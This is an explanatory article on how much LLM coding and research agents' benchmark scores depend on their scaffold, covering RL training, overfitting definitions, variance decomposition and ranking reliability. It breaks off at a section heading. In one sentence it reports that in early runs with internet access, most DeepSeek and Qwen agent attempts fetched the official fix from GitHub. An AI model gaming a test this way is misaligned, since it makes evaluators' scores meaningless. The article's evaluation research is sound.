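# Scaffold sensitivity of LLM agents: does behaviour learned by reinforcement survive a change of prompt or scaffold?

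## What is a scaffold, and what would it mean for an agent to overfit to one?

Scaffold sensitivity is how much an AI agent's results change when the software around its language model changes but the model stays the same. A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, so to repair a program or search a website, it needs software that supplies the task, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results. That software is the scaffold, and the model and scaffold together make an LLM agent. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to make models better agents. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. This training happens in a particular scaffold, with its own prompts, tool names and command formats, but users may run the finished model in a different one. Whether the learned behaviour survives that change matters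 to anyone who chooses a model by its benchmark score, and to safety evaluators, whose tests also run in a scaffold.

The terms "scaffold" and "harness" have no settled meanings. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and "harness" for the code that calls the model and executes its tool calls. It also records a broader usage, in which "harness" means everything except the model. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the two are hard to separate because the running program keeps reassembling the instructions and tool lists. One word for both is therefore enough. "Scaffold" is the safer choice because, as de Macedo notes in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), "harness" in machine learning also means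 the program that runs a system against a benchmark and grades the outcome.

### One turn of the loop

An agent works in turns. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the task description, the standing instructions, the list of tools and the record of earlier turns. The model answers with text, usually some reasoning followed by a proposed action. The scaffold then parses the answer, searching it for an action in the expected format. If it finds one, it runs the action (a terminal command, say) and adds the output to the history. If the text does not fit the format, the scaffold may return an error message, try again or end the run. Unless the run has ended, the turns continue until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence and classes every step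 outside the model's answer as a design decision in the scaffold. The full record of one run, with its prompts, actions and results, is called a trajectory.

Zhang and colleagues also give a notation for this. Let sₜ be everything the system holds at turn t. The scaffold uses a function c to turn this state into a prompt, and the model receives only that prompt, c(sₜ). It then produces action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | c(sₜ)), where π is the policy, the rule that maps what the agent receives to its next action. In an LLM agent, the policy is the language model with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) held fixed. Only what c puts back into the prompt carries over from one turn to the next.

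Training changes the weights, usually while c stays fixed. Moving the agent to another scaffold keeps those weights but changes c and how actions are parsed and run. The open question is how well weights trained under one c work under another.

### The parts of a scaffold

Taxonomies differ in how finely they cut. De Macedo requires four elements: a loop, tools, management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, count six. For the purpose of asking what might fail to carry over, a slightly longer list is useful:

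- The system prompt holds the standing instructions, such as the agent's role and working rules. Some scaffolds add a planning phase before any change to the code. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode do so, as Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan point out in *DCAS* (2026).
- Tool definitions give the names, arguments and descriptions of the operations on offer.
- The action syntax is the exact form in which the model must write an action for the parser to accept it.
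- The history policy governs what stays in the prompt as the run grows. A simple scaffold appends everything. The ninety-line specimen in *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, keeps the system prompt and the last 30% of turns word for word and drops the middle.
- Budgets cap the number of turns, the amount of text, the time or the cost.
- Checks include running tests, asking a person for permission and blocking dangerous commands.
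- The stopping rule fixes what counts as the end of a run.

Some of these features are surface form, meaning they can change without changing the task. Tags, tool names, action syntax and the order of the prompt's sections are all surface form. The turn limit is not, because raising it from 50 to 200 lets the agent do more.

### One coding step, presented twice

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to fix a loop in `client.py` that stops one attempt too early. Line 42 is `while tries < limit:` and should be `while tries <= limit:`.

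In a scaffold with named tools, the model acts by choosing from a list of commands. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used a scaffold of this type, modelled closely on the earlier SWE-agent. Besides ordinary shell commands, it offers `open`, `search_file`, `edit` and `submit`. The `edit` command replaces a range of lines with new text, which the model must indent correctly. To fix line 42, the model would give the range 42 to 42 and write out the whole corrected line, including the leading spaces. It can leave out the path if the file is already open, because the scaffold keeps track of which file is open. When the repair is finished, the model issues `submit`, which ends the run.

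The other scaffold, *mini-swe-agent*, has a core of about a hundred lines and a single tool, the bash shell, according to its PyPI page. It does not need the structured channel through which many models return tool calls. In the version that *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) examines, the scaffold extracts the command from the text of the reply. To change the operator on line 42 in place, the model might write `sed -i '42s/</<=/' client.py`, which prints nothing when it succeeds, so the model must run another command if the line needs checking. Each command also runs as an independent process, so a change of directory in one turn has no effect on the next.

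Both actions produce an identical file, so a test suite would give the same result. But the texts of the two actions have little in common beyond the line number and the new operator. A model trained only with `edit` might fix the bug just as well from the shell. Or it might call `edit`, which the shell doesn't have, and fail to fix a bug it had correctly located.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

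In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce recorded examples. For agents, these examples are trajectories, usually from successful runs and often from a stronger model. Golubev and colleagues instead used the model's own successes. They ran the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct ten times on each training task, kept the 6,548 trajectories whose code changes passed the tests, and fine-tuned the model on those, leaving out turns that had triggered formatting errors. Their main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. The model's pass@1 on it (the share of tasks solved in a single attempt) rose from 11.4% to 20.5%. They had traced the low starting score mainly to badly formatted commands, so part of the gain probably came from learning one scaffold's syntax.

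In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts and receives a reward, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. Golubev and colleagues applied RL after fine-tuning. For each task, the current model produced ten trajectories. Each trajectory earned 1 if the final code passed the tests and 0 if it did not, less a penalty for very long trajectories. The training algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each trajectory's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of the ten trajectories succeed and none is overlong. The average is then 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each success scores +2 and each failure −0.5. The algorithm applies a trajectory's score to every token (word or word fragment) the model wrote in it, including both the diagnosis of the bug and the syntax of the `edit` command. Two stages of RL brought pass@1 to 39.0% in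 the same SWE-agent-style scaffold.

RL generates its own data by running the model in a scaffold and rewarding what it does there, so an agent trained this way usually has no experience of scaffolds outside the training set. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) lists several projects that hold the scaffold constant and train the model, and *SWE-RM* (2025) describes RL training in OpenHands, a widely used open-source scaffold. Each batch takes a lot of computation, which gives developers a reason to keep the setup simple. A single training batch in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) consists of 1,024 runs, 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks, with up to 200 turns per run and a working software environment for each. Recorded data for SFT can be just as narrow. Thangarajah and colleagues name four prominent open collections of coding trajectories, all gathered in OpenHands alone.

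There are exceptions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes synthesising training data with varied environments, tool definitions and interaction formats, and attributes the model's steady scores across scaffolds to this variety. The PyPI page for mini-swe-agent instead recommends the bare shell to people who train models and "don't want to overfit to a specific agent scaffold". That advice is plausible, but a model can also overfit to the conventions of a bare shell.

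### A formal definition of prompt overfitting

Overfitting means learning features of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a definition for agents that act through text. The definition starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step without full knowledge of its surroundings. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state after each action, and an observation function that turns each state into a textual description. It also has a set of goals, a reward that depends on the goal, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

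Aissi and colleagues add to this a set of prompt formulations. Each formulation Pᵢ turns an observation and a goal into a prompt. In their set, one formulation puts the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory on separate lines. Another reorders these items, a third wraps them in tags, and a fourth paraphrases them in ordinary prose. They require every formulation to preserve information, by which they mean that the best possible policy working from Pᵢ earns as much reward, on average, as the best possible policy working from the original observations and goals.

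Now write J(π, P) for the expected total reward of policy π when its prompts follow formulation P. A policy trained on Pᵢ shows prompt overfitting if the set contains some other formulation Pⱼ for which

J(π, Pᵢ) is significantly higher than J(π, Pⱼ).

Aissi and colleagues did find such drops in small models after RL in two text environments.

Two features of the definition need care. The condition on information concerns the best possible policy, which may be far better than the model at hand. A prompt full of tags can be lossless in this sense and still be harder for a small model to use. The definition also has no term for the model before training. Suppose a model always did badly with tags, and RL raised its reward by the same amount in every formulation. The inequality would hold, though training had added no dependence on form. To isolate what training added, one has to compare the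 gap after training with the gap before it:

J(after, Pᵢ) − J(after, Pⱼ) > J(before, Pᵢ) − J(before, Pⱼ).

A prompt formulation changes only the model's input, whereas a scaffold also affects what the model can do. Comparing scaffolds fairly therefore also requires that both give access to the same information and that each has an equivalent for every action in the other. `edit` and `sed` meet this condition for repairing line 42, but a scaffold with web search and one without it do not.

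### Three different causes of "sensitivity"

A difference in scores between two scaffolds can come from the scaffolds alone. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues found that the same model solved 10.7 percentage points more tasks with their purpose-built tools than with a plain Linux shell. The tools made the work easier for the models of the time, and overfitting could not explain the difference because the experiment involved no training. For the same reason, *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, treats scaffold comparisons as meaningful only under identical web access, budgets and prompts.

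A model can also be weaker in one scaffold before the training under study begins. *LEGO-RL* (2026) applied RL in three coding scaffolds, where the starting model solved 64.0%, 62.4% and 57.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The study therefore measures each improvement against the starting score in that scaffold. Comparing only final scores could have led the researchers to mistake an existing difference for an effect of their training.

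Overfitting is the remaining case, in which training adds the dependence on the scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues report results for Qwen3-32B before and after another team fine-tuned it on OpenHands trajectories. They show how easy it is to confuse overfitting with a weakness the model had before training. The training here is SFT, and the figures are pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified.

| Scaffold | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
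|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (used in training) | 29.0% | 52.6% |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| OpenCode | 18.4% | 8.4% |

The right-hand column alone suggests overfitting in both unfamiliar scaffolds. But in mini-swe-agent the model started 21 points below its OpenHands score and ended 15 points below, so training narrowed the gap. In OpenCode the gap widened from about 11 points to 44, and the model finished worse than it began. The cause was mundane: OpenCode's parser could not read the format in which the fine-tuned model wrote its tool calls, and most runs contained no valid action at all. That is a dependence added by training, though a score of 8.4% obtained this way reveals very little about whether the model can still find and repair a bug. (The 52.6% comes from the fine-tuned model's developers, and Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other five tests themselves.)

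In most such studies, the model "before training" has already been through some training. One of the models that Thangarajah and colleagues list as an untrained base has "Instruct" in its name, meaning that its developer had trained it to follow instructions. A weakness that looks original may therefore be left over from an earlier round of training in a scaffold that nobody outside the developer knows about. Comparing the model before and after training, or computing what share of the gain survives a change of scaffold, can isolate only the effect of the latest round.

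## How much does the scaffold change an agent's score?

Estimates of how much the scaffold changes a single model's score range from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points. The studies tested finished models in different scaffolds and did no training of their own, so a gap they report is not in itself a sign of overfitting. But before blaming training for a drop in another scaffold, researchers need to know how much scores vary between scaffolds without further training.

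### Gaps of ten points or more

Among early coding agents, the same model often scored very differently in different scaffolds. *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists published scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's scores range from 23.0% in the SWE-agent scaffold to 38.8% in Agentless, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's range from 33.6% to 53.0%. Different teams produced these scores, so the scaffold was probably not the only thing that changed.

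*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models and scaffolds on common infrastructure. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset, its leaderboard includes results for SWE-agent and HAL Generalist, a multi-purpose scaffold also used for customer-service tasks and for reproducing research papers. Zhang and colleagues quote leaderboard scores of 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with HAL Generalist for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 46% and 12% for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. Each gap is 17 tasks out of 50. The scores don't show whether general tools suit repository work badly or something in the scaffold broke. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look weaker than it is.

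*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a benchmark of longer software tasks and used SWE-agent for its main results. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite later figures for the benchmark from a leaderboard page by Morph, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Changing the scaffold therefore changed Opus's score by 9.5 points, while the six leading models in the standardised scaffold were within 4.9 points of each other. Anthropic makes both Opus and Claude Code, which may explain part of the difference between the two scaffolds.

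The most carefully planned of these comparisons concerns GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that call for web search, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the hypotheses and design before collecting data. The study compares three scaffolds:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, one role plans, a second acts and a third reviews the progress.
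- In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a whole plan before it may use any tool.

Each of five models attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with up to three attempts per question in each scaffold. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold scores on Level 2.

| Model | All runs | Without runs hit by an API fault |
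|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The fault was in Anthropic's service, which sometimes returned an error code that the company's own software library could not read. It mostly affected Opus and Sonnet runs in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong answers, as the first column does, understates the planning scaffolds' lead. Leaving them out may overstate it, because the error came from a tool that fetches web pages. Questions that need many pages may have triggered it more often, so the remaining questions may be easier. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

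Part of that gap may also come from the tools. ReAct had a web browser instead of the planning scaffolds' search tool, and it had no text editor. Opus gained almost equally from the two planning scaffolds, which shared the same tools. Gemini's scores on those two scaffolds give a cleaner comparison. It answered 86.0% of the Level 2 questions in the planner-then-executor scaffold and 75.2% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, although the confidence intervals overlap.

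Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Without the faulty runs, the prediction held within the Claude family on Level 1, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. It failed on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all.

### Similar scores at very different cost

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The largest gap between scaffolds for the same model was therefore 8 points, though the paper's separate count of failures implies slightly different totals and a largest gap of 10. Both figures are much smaller than the leaderboard's 34-point gap.

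The scaffolds differed far more in token use. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose did. Part of this gap may come from differences in how tokens were counted, which Vats and Golev name as a likely contributor. Goose's total works out at roughly 13,000 tokens per attempt, or about 700 per turn with Qwen, which is very little for a scaffold that has to send its instructions and history to the model at every turn.

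*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study from Shandong University, includes repeated runs of an unchanged setup, which most of the other comparisons lack. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The tasks included the 45 hardest in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators expected to take more than an hour. Four of the models also ran on 447 other tasks from the benchmark. The agents had no internet access, because in early runs with access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from GitHub.

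No scaffold consistently scored highest. Averaged over the seven models, the three scaffolds' scores were within 1.5 points of each other on the hard tasks. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

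There were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B solved 8 to 9 points fewer of the 447 tasks in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 14 points more of the hard tasks in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, but on the larger set its scores in the two scaffolds differed by less than 2 points. Qwen probably did worse in OpenCode because of how OpenCode handled long replies. Every scaffold run had a cap on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended this way, and all but one failed. Raising the cap increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but is not statistically significant.

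Other benchmarks also give mixed results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 barely moved across three scaffolds, but Inkling's solve rate was 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the Pi scaffold than in the other two. On a *LongHarness Bench* (2026) task that requires tracing a program's execution, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% with no scaffold and 96% in OpenCode, which used more than ten times as many input tokens. But in *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests code for computer games, every model in the scaffold comparison had its highest solve rate in Claude Code. A scaffold can therefore have a consistent advantage on one kind of work even if it has none on repository repairs.

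### How much would the score change anyway?

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, because a model's output is partly random and a small early difference can change the rest of the run. Liu and Han call this change of outcome a flip. On the hard tasks, rerunning an agent in the same scaffold flipped a median of 13% of outcomes. Changing the scaffold also flipped 13%, and changing the model flipped 26%.

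Flips mostly cancel out in the total, but not completely. If each of k flipped tasks is equally likely to go either way, the net change has a standard deviation of √k tasks. A rerun on 45 tasks flips about six of them, so the standard deviation is about 2.4 tasks, or more than 5 points. Two single runs in different scaffolds could easily differ by 8 points because of flips alone. Flips are unlikely to explain the gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Even if a rerun flipped half of its 50 tasks, the standard deviation would be 5 tasks, and both models lost 17.

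Testing on more tasks makes scores more reliable, but a single run can still be misleading. In the first run on 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a difference that would have been statistically significant if that had been the only run. Liu and Han also cite Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran unchanged setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

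Variation between runs also makes it hard to tell whether different scaffolds let an agent solve different tasks. If two scaffolds each solve 40 tasks, with 30 in common, together they solve 50, but two runs of a single scaffold would also solve more than 40 combined. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a set of experiments with a small coding agent, the agent's basic version failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Two modified versions solved 7 of those 83 at least once, but in only 10 of 664 attempts. The paper does not attribute these successes to the modifications, because an agent with a one-in-ten chance of solving a task has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row.

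Liu and Han tested whether one scaffold reliably solves some tasks that another doesn't. For two Qwen models, they looked at the 12 cases in which exactly one of a pair of scaffolds solved the task in each of the first two runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times in 5 cases, and a different one succeeded each time in 7. That is about what chance would produce, but 12 cases are too few to reveal a modest effect.

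Hardware and outside services also add variation. The fault in Anthropic's service doubled or halved the apparent gap for Opus on GAIA, depending on how one counts the failed runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name, and that aggregators may serve versions compressed to different degrees. Speed can also matter, because an agent on a slow machine gets less done within the time limit. Liu and Han checked this for one setup in which nine OpenCode attempts had run out of time. A longer limit removed every timeout but changed the number of solved tasks by only one. To limit such differences, the official Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard forbids entrants to change time, processor, memory or storage limits and requires five attempts per task, according to Guo and colleagues.

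### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that it often does. They limit this claim to long tasks and to leading models of similar ability, and they offer a way to test it. Write B(M, H) for the score of model M in scaffold H. Over a full grid of models and scaffolds, the variance of the scores splits into three parts:

Var(B) = variance of the models' mean scores + variance of the scaffolds' mean scores + interaction.

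The interaction is whatever remains after each model and each scaffold has received its average effect. It is large when a scaffold helps some models more than others. Suppose two models have these invented scores:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 58 | 54 |
| Mean | 45 | 59 | 52 |

The model means are each 2 points from the overall mean of 52, so the model term is 2² = 4. The scaffold means are each 7 points from it, so the scaffold term is 7² = 49. The four scores differ from 52 by −12, +8, −2 and +6, and the average of the squared differences is 62, which leaves 62 − 4 − 49 = 9 for the interaction. Scaffold choice accounts for most of the variation in this table, but the better model depends on the scaffold, since B leads by 10 points in X and A leads by 2 in Y.

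Replacing B with a much stronger model that scores 80 and 88 raises the model term from 4 to 289 but leaves the scaffold term at 49 and the interaction at 9. Whether scaffolds matter more than models therefore depends on which scaffolds and models are compared.

Zhang and colleagues tested each of three models with each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each figure is the mean of two runs, in percent.

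| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The minimal scaffold keeps the entire history and does not retry failed tool calls. The improved one compresses the history, retries and returns clearer error messages. The full one adds checks after each step and can return to an earlier state. Applied to this table, the formula gives about 0.6 for the models, 16.7 for the scaffolds and 1.8 for the interaction, so the scaffolds account for almost nine-tenths of the variance. (The paper's headline figure is a ratio of 7.8 to 1. It compares the average variance across scaffolds with the average variance across models, and both averages include the interaction.)

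The scaffold effect in the grid is probably real, since all three models improve at each step, but much of its advantage over the model effect comes from the study's design. The researchers chose models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and built scaffolds that differ in the features their theory treats as decisive. They disclose these choices and do not claim that the ratio of the two effects holds elsewhere. The two runs also agree unusually well. No cell changed by more than one point, although if a rerun changes the outcome of 7% of 100 tasks, the net change has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. A replication by another team would be useful.

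In other grids, the model matters more than the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 2.7% of the variance in individual outcomes to the model, 0.3% to the scaffold and 32% to the task. Liu and Han report that on the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. Neither result refutes the claim of Zhang and colleagues unless the models were close in ability, and a group of twelve probably was not.

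Liu and Han's results on the 45 hard tasks allow a fairer test. GLM-5.3-Flash, HY4-Preview, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had fairly similar averages, between 19 and 24 solved tasks. For these four, the formula gives roughly 18 for the models, 0.6 for the scaffolds and 13 for the interaction. Random variation inflates all three terms because each cell has only one or two runs, and the four models were selected after the results were known. Still, even among comparable models, the scaffold has almost no effect on average, and its remaining influence depends on which model it is paired with.

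### Why the studies disagree

The gap between scaffolds depends partly on how good the worst one is. A scaffold that is badly connected to the benchmark can produce a gap of almost any size. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Developers have presumably fixed most faults of this kind in widely used products.

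A simple scaffold can still do well. mini-SWE-agent also keeps its entire history and has just one tool, and it did as well as Claude Code. The minimal scaffold of Zhang and colleagues may have suffered from tight limits. Their agents had 50 steps per task and at most 4,096 tokens per reply, whereas in Liu and Han's study DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. The logs of Zhang and colleagues give some support to this explanation. In the minimal scaffold, agents often reached a plausible repair and then ran out of steps, lost track of relevant information or broke something else. A scaffold that saves steps helps more when the step limit is low. Liu and Han mention a related experiment by Lewis, in which better management of the history nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could read only 20,000 tokens at a time.

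Newer models may also need less help from a scaffold. In 2024, SWE-agent's specialised tools raised scores by 10.7 points over a plain shell. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, and in a separate test its shell, Claude Opus 5's result on the 45 hard tasks changed by at most one task. But better models can't fully explain the difference, because Starace found gaps above 10 points in several 2026 models. The kind of task may matter more. A shell gives a coding agent nearly everything it needs to repair a repository, whereas a GAIA question can depend on how well the agent searches the web.

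The argument that scaffolds matter more on longer tasks is stronger than the evidence for it. Longer tasks give a scaffold more opportunities to lose information or recover from an error, which is why Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to long tasks. In Liu and Han's data, tasks rated at more than an hour produced the largest single difference, 14 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but no clear difference on average.

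Small samples also explain some of the disagreement, because they can either hide a real effect or produce a spurious one. For MiniMax, the 8-point gap between Goose and OpenCode has a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points, so Vats and Golev's results are compatible with no effect and with one as large as some of those on GAIA. They also gave all three scaffolds largely the same system prompt, which removed one of the usual differences between the products.

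A gap of 30 points between two scaffolds is a reason to check whether one has a fault, lacks a tool or sets a limit that holds the agent back. On repository repair tasks, differences of a few points are normal among mature scaffolds with adequate limits, and whether larger ones occur depends on the model.

### Do model rankings survive a change of scaffold?

A scaffold that adds 10 points to every model's score doesn't change the ranking. Only the interaction between model and scaffold can reorder the models. In the invented table, the scaffold term of 49 doesn't affect whether A or B is better, but their order reverses between scaffolds because the interaction term of 9 exceeds the model term of 4.

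In the early scores that *Satori-SWE* lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o in all three scaffolds with scores for both models, by 10.6 points in SWE-agent, 12.0 in Agentless and 17.4 in AutoCodeRover. But GPT-4o in Agentless (38.8%) beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent (33.6%), so a leaderboard that mixed scaffolds could have ranked the weaker model first.

Starace cites a larger study by Ndzomga, which covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. It found that the rank order stayed stable across scaffolds, although absolute scores became harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues instead found frequent reversals. Their results allow nine comparisons of two models across two scaffolds, and the models' order changed in six. Three of those six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

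Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, approached the question through a statistical model of results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their measure of agreement between two scaffolds is

ρ = (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n + σ²_MA + σ²_e/n).

σ²_M is the variance from consistent differences between models, σ²_IM is the variance from some models being better at particular tasks, σ²_MA is the variance from some models suiting particular scaffolds, σ²_e is the remaining variance, and n is the number of tasks. The numerator contains the differences between models that would appear under both scaffolds, and the denominator adds those that appear under only one. A value near 1 means that two scaffolds rank the models almost identically.

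The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce research papers. They are considerably uncertain, and the 95% interval for the lower one runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and few models ran in all of them. The data for SWE-bench Verified Mini cover 24 models in 26 combinations of model and scaffold, so only two models can have run in both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues could not tell from the pooled results whether models or scaffolds contribute more variance overall.

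Changing the scaffold can reorder models with similar scores while leaving the order of widely separated models unchanged. In Liu and Han's results on the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 came first in every scaffold, with 36 to 38 solved tasks, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B always came last, with 10 to 15. HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose scores were closer, averaged the same score in Claude Code, but HY4 was 4.5 tasks ahead in mini-SWE-agent and DeepSeek was 4.5 tasks ahead in OpenCode.

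Adding tasks does little to settle such cases, because it shrinks only the terms that the formula divides by n, and σ²_MA is not one of them. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online Mind2Web. An evaluator who wants to rank models, and not just finished products, has to run the models in more scaffolds.

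## Which parts of the prompt and scaffold matter?

Two complete scaffolds differ in dozens of ways, so a gap between their scores doesn't show which difference caused it. Experiments that change one part at a time are better at identifying the cause. In recent models, renaming or reordering things usually has little effect on scores. Scores tend to fall more when a parser rejects the agent's output, the scaffold drops information the agent needs, or the run ends too early.

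Unlike renaming a tool, which changes only form, removing information or shortening the run changes what the agent knows or can do, so a drop in score after either of these changes is weak evidence of overfitting. Unless stated otherwise, the researchers below tested finished models and did no training.

### Wording and layout

A language model computes its next token from the exact tokens in the prompt, so an extra space or a capital letter can change its answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured this with few-shot prompts, which include solved examples before the question. Changing only the formatting moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. The sensitivity remained in larger models, with more examples, and after instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions). How well a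 format worked for one model also only weakly predicted how well it worked for another.

That figure is an extreme case from a small 2023 model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts, which found that GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than the less capable GPT-3.5, but that no format was always best. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the separator between few-shot examples can still shift accuracy by 30 points. Rewording the instructions also changed both the scores and the ranking of 20 models on 39 tasks, in a study by Mizrahi and colleagues described in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

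Some of these losses occur after the model has answered. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) put the same questions to four models in five "wrappers" meant to change only the format of the answer. The study padded the prompts to a fixed number of characters to keep length from distorting the comparison. Across 140,000 answers, the differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the grading program could parse the reply. A correct answer could therefore be marked wrong because it was written in an unexpected form.

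Most of this evidence comes from questions the model answers in a single reply. An agent has many turns, so it may recover from a misreading or make further errors because of it. The effect could therefore be smaller or larger in agents than in single replies.

### What the agent can see

In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to decide when to irrigate and fertilise crops on simulated farms. At each decision, the prompt described the farm in 15 labelled fields. After training, the researchers changed the labels or removed information from the fields, but left the task unchanged. They scored the agent on a scale where 0 is the result of doing nothing and 1 is the result of following a fixed set of agronomic rules.

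The trained model scored between 4.4 and 5.4 with the original fields, and it stayed in that range when the researchers renamed the fields, anonymised them, added new ones, or removed the weather information or the record of past actions. But when they removed the four fields on the state of the farm's resources, the average score fell to 0.94. The agent could no longer tell whether an input was needed, and unnecessary inputs still cost money.

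This directly tests a policy after RL and shows no sign of overfitting to field names. It does suggest that training can make a model depend on particular information. Without the four fields, the trained model scored 0.45 lower on average than the model before training. But results varied widely between the three training runs, and one still produced a model that scored higher than the model before training.

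A scaffold can also give the model access to the answer. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 350 GitHub issues, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that many task environments still contained the repository's later history, including the official fix. They removed that history and retested eight models on 300 of the tasks with the scaffold unchanged. No model improved, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points. If only one of two scaffolds removes the later history, their scores can differ because of access to the fix, regardless of how well either scaffold suits the model.

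### Tool names and tool schemas

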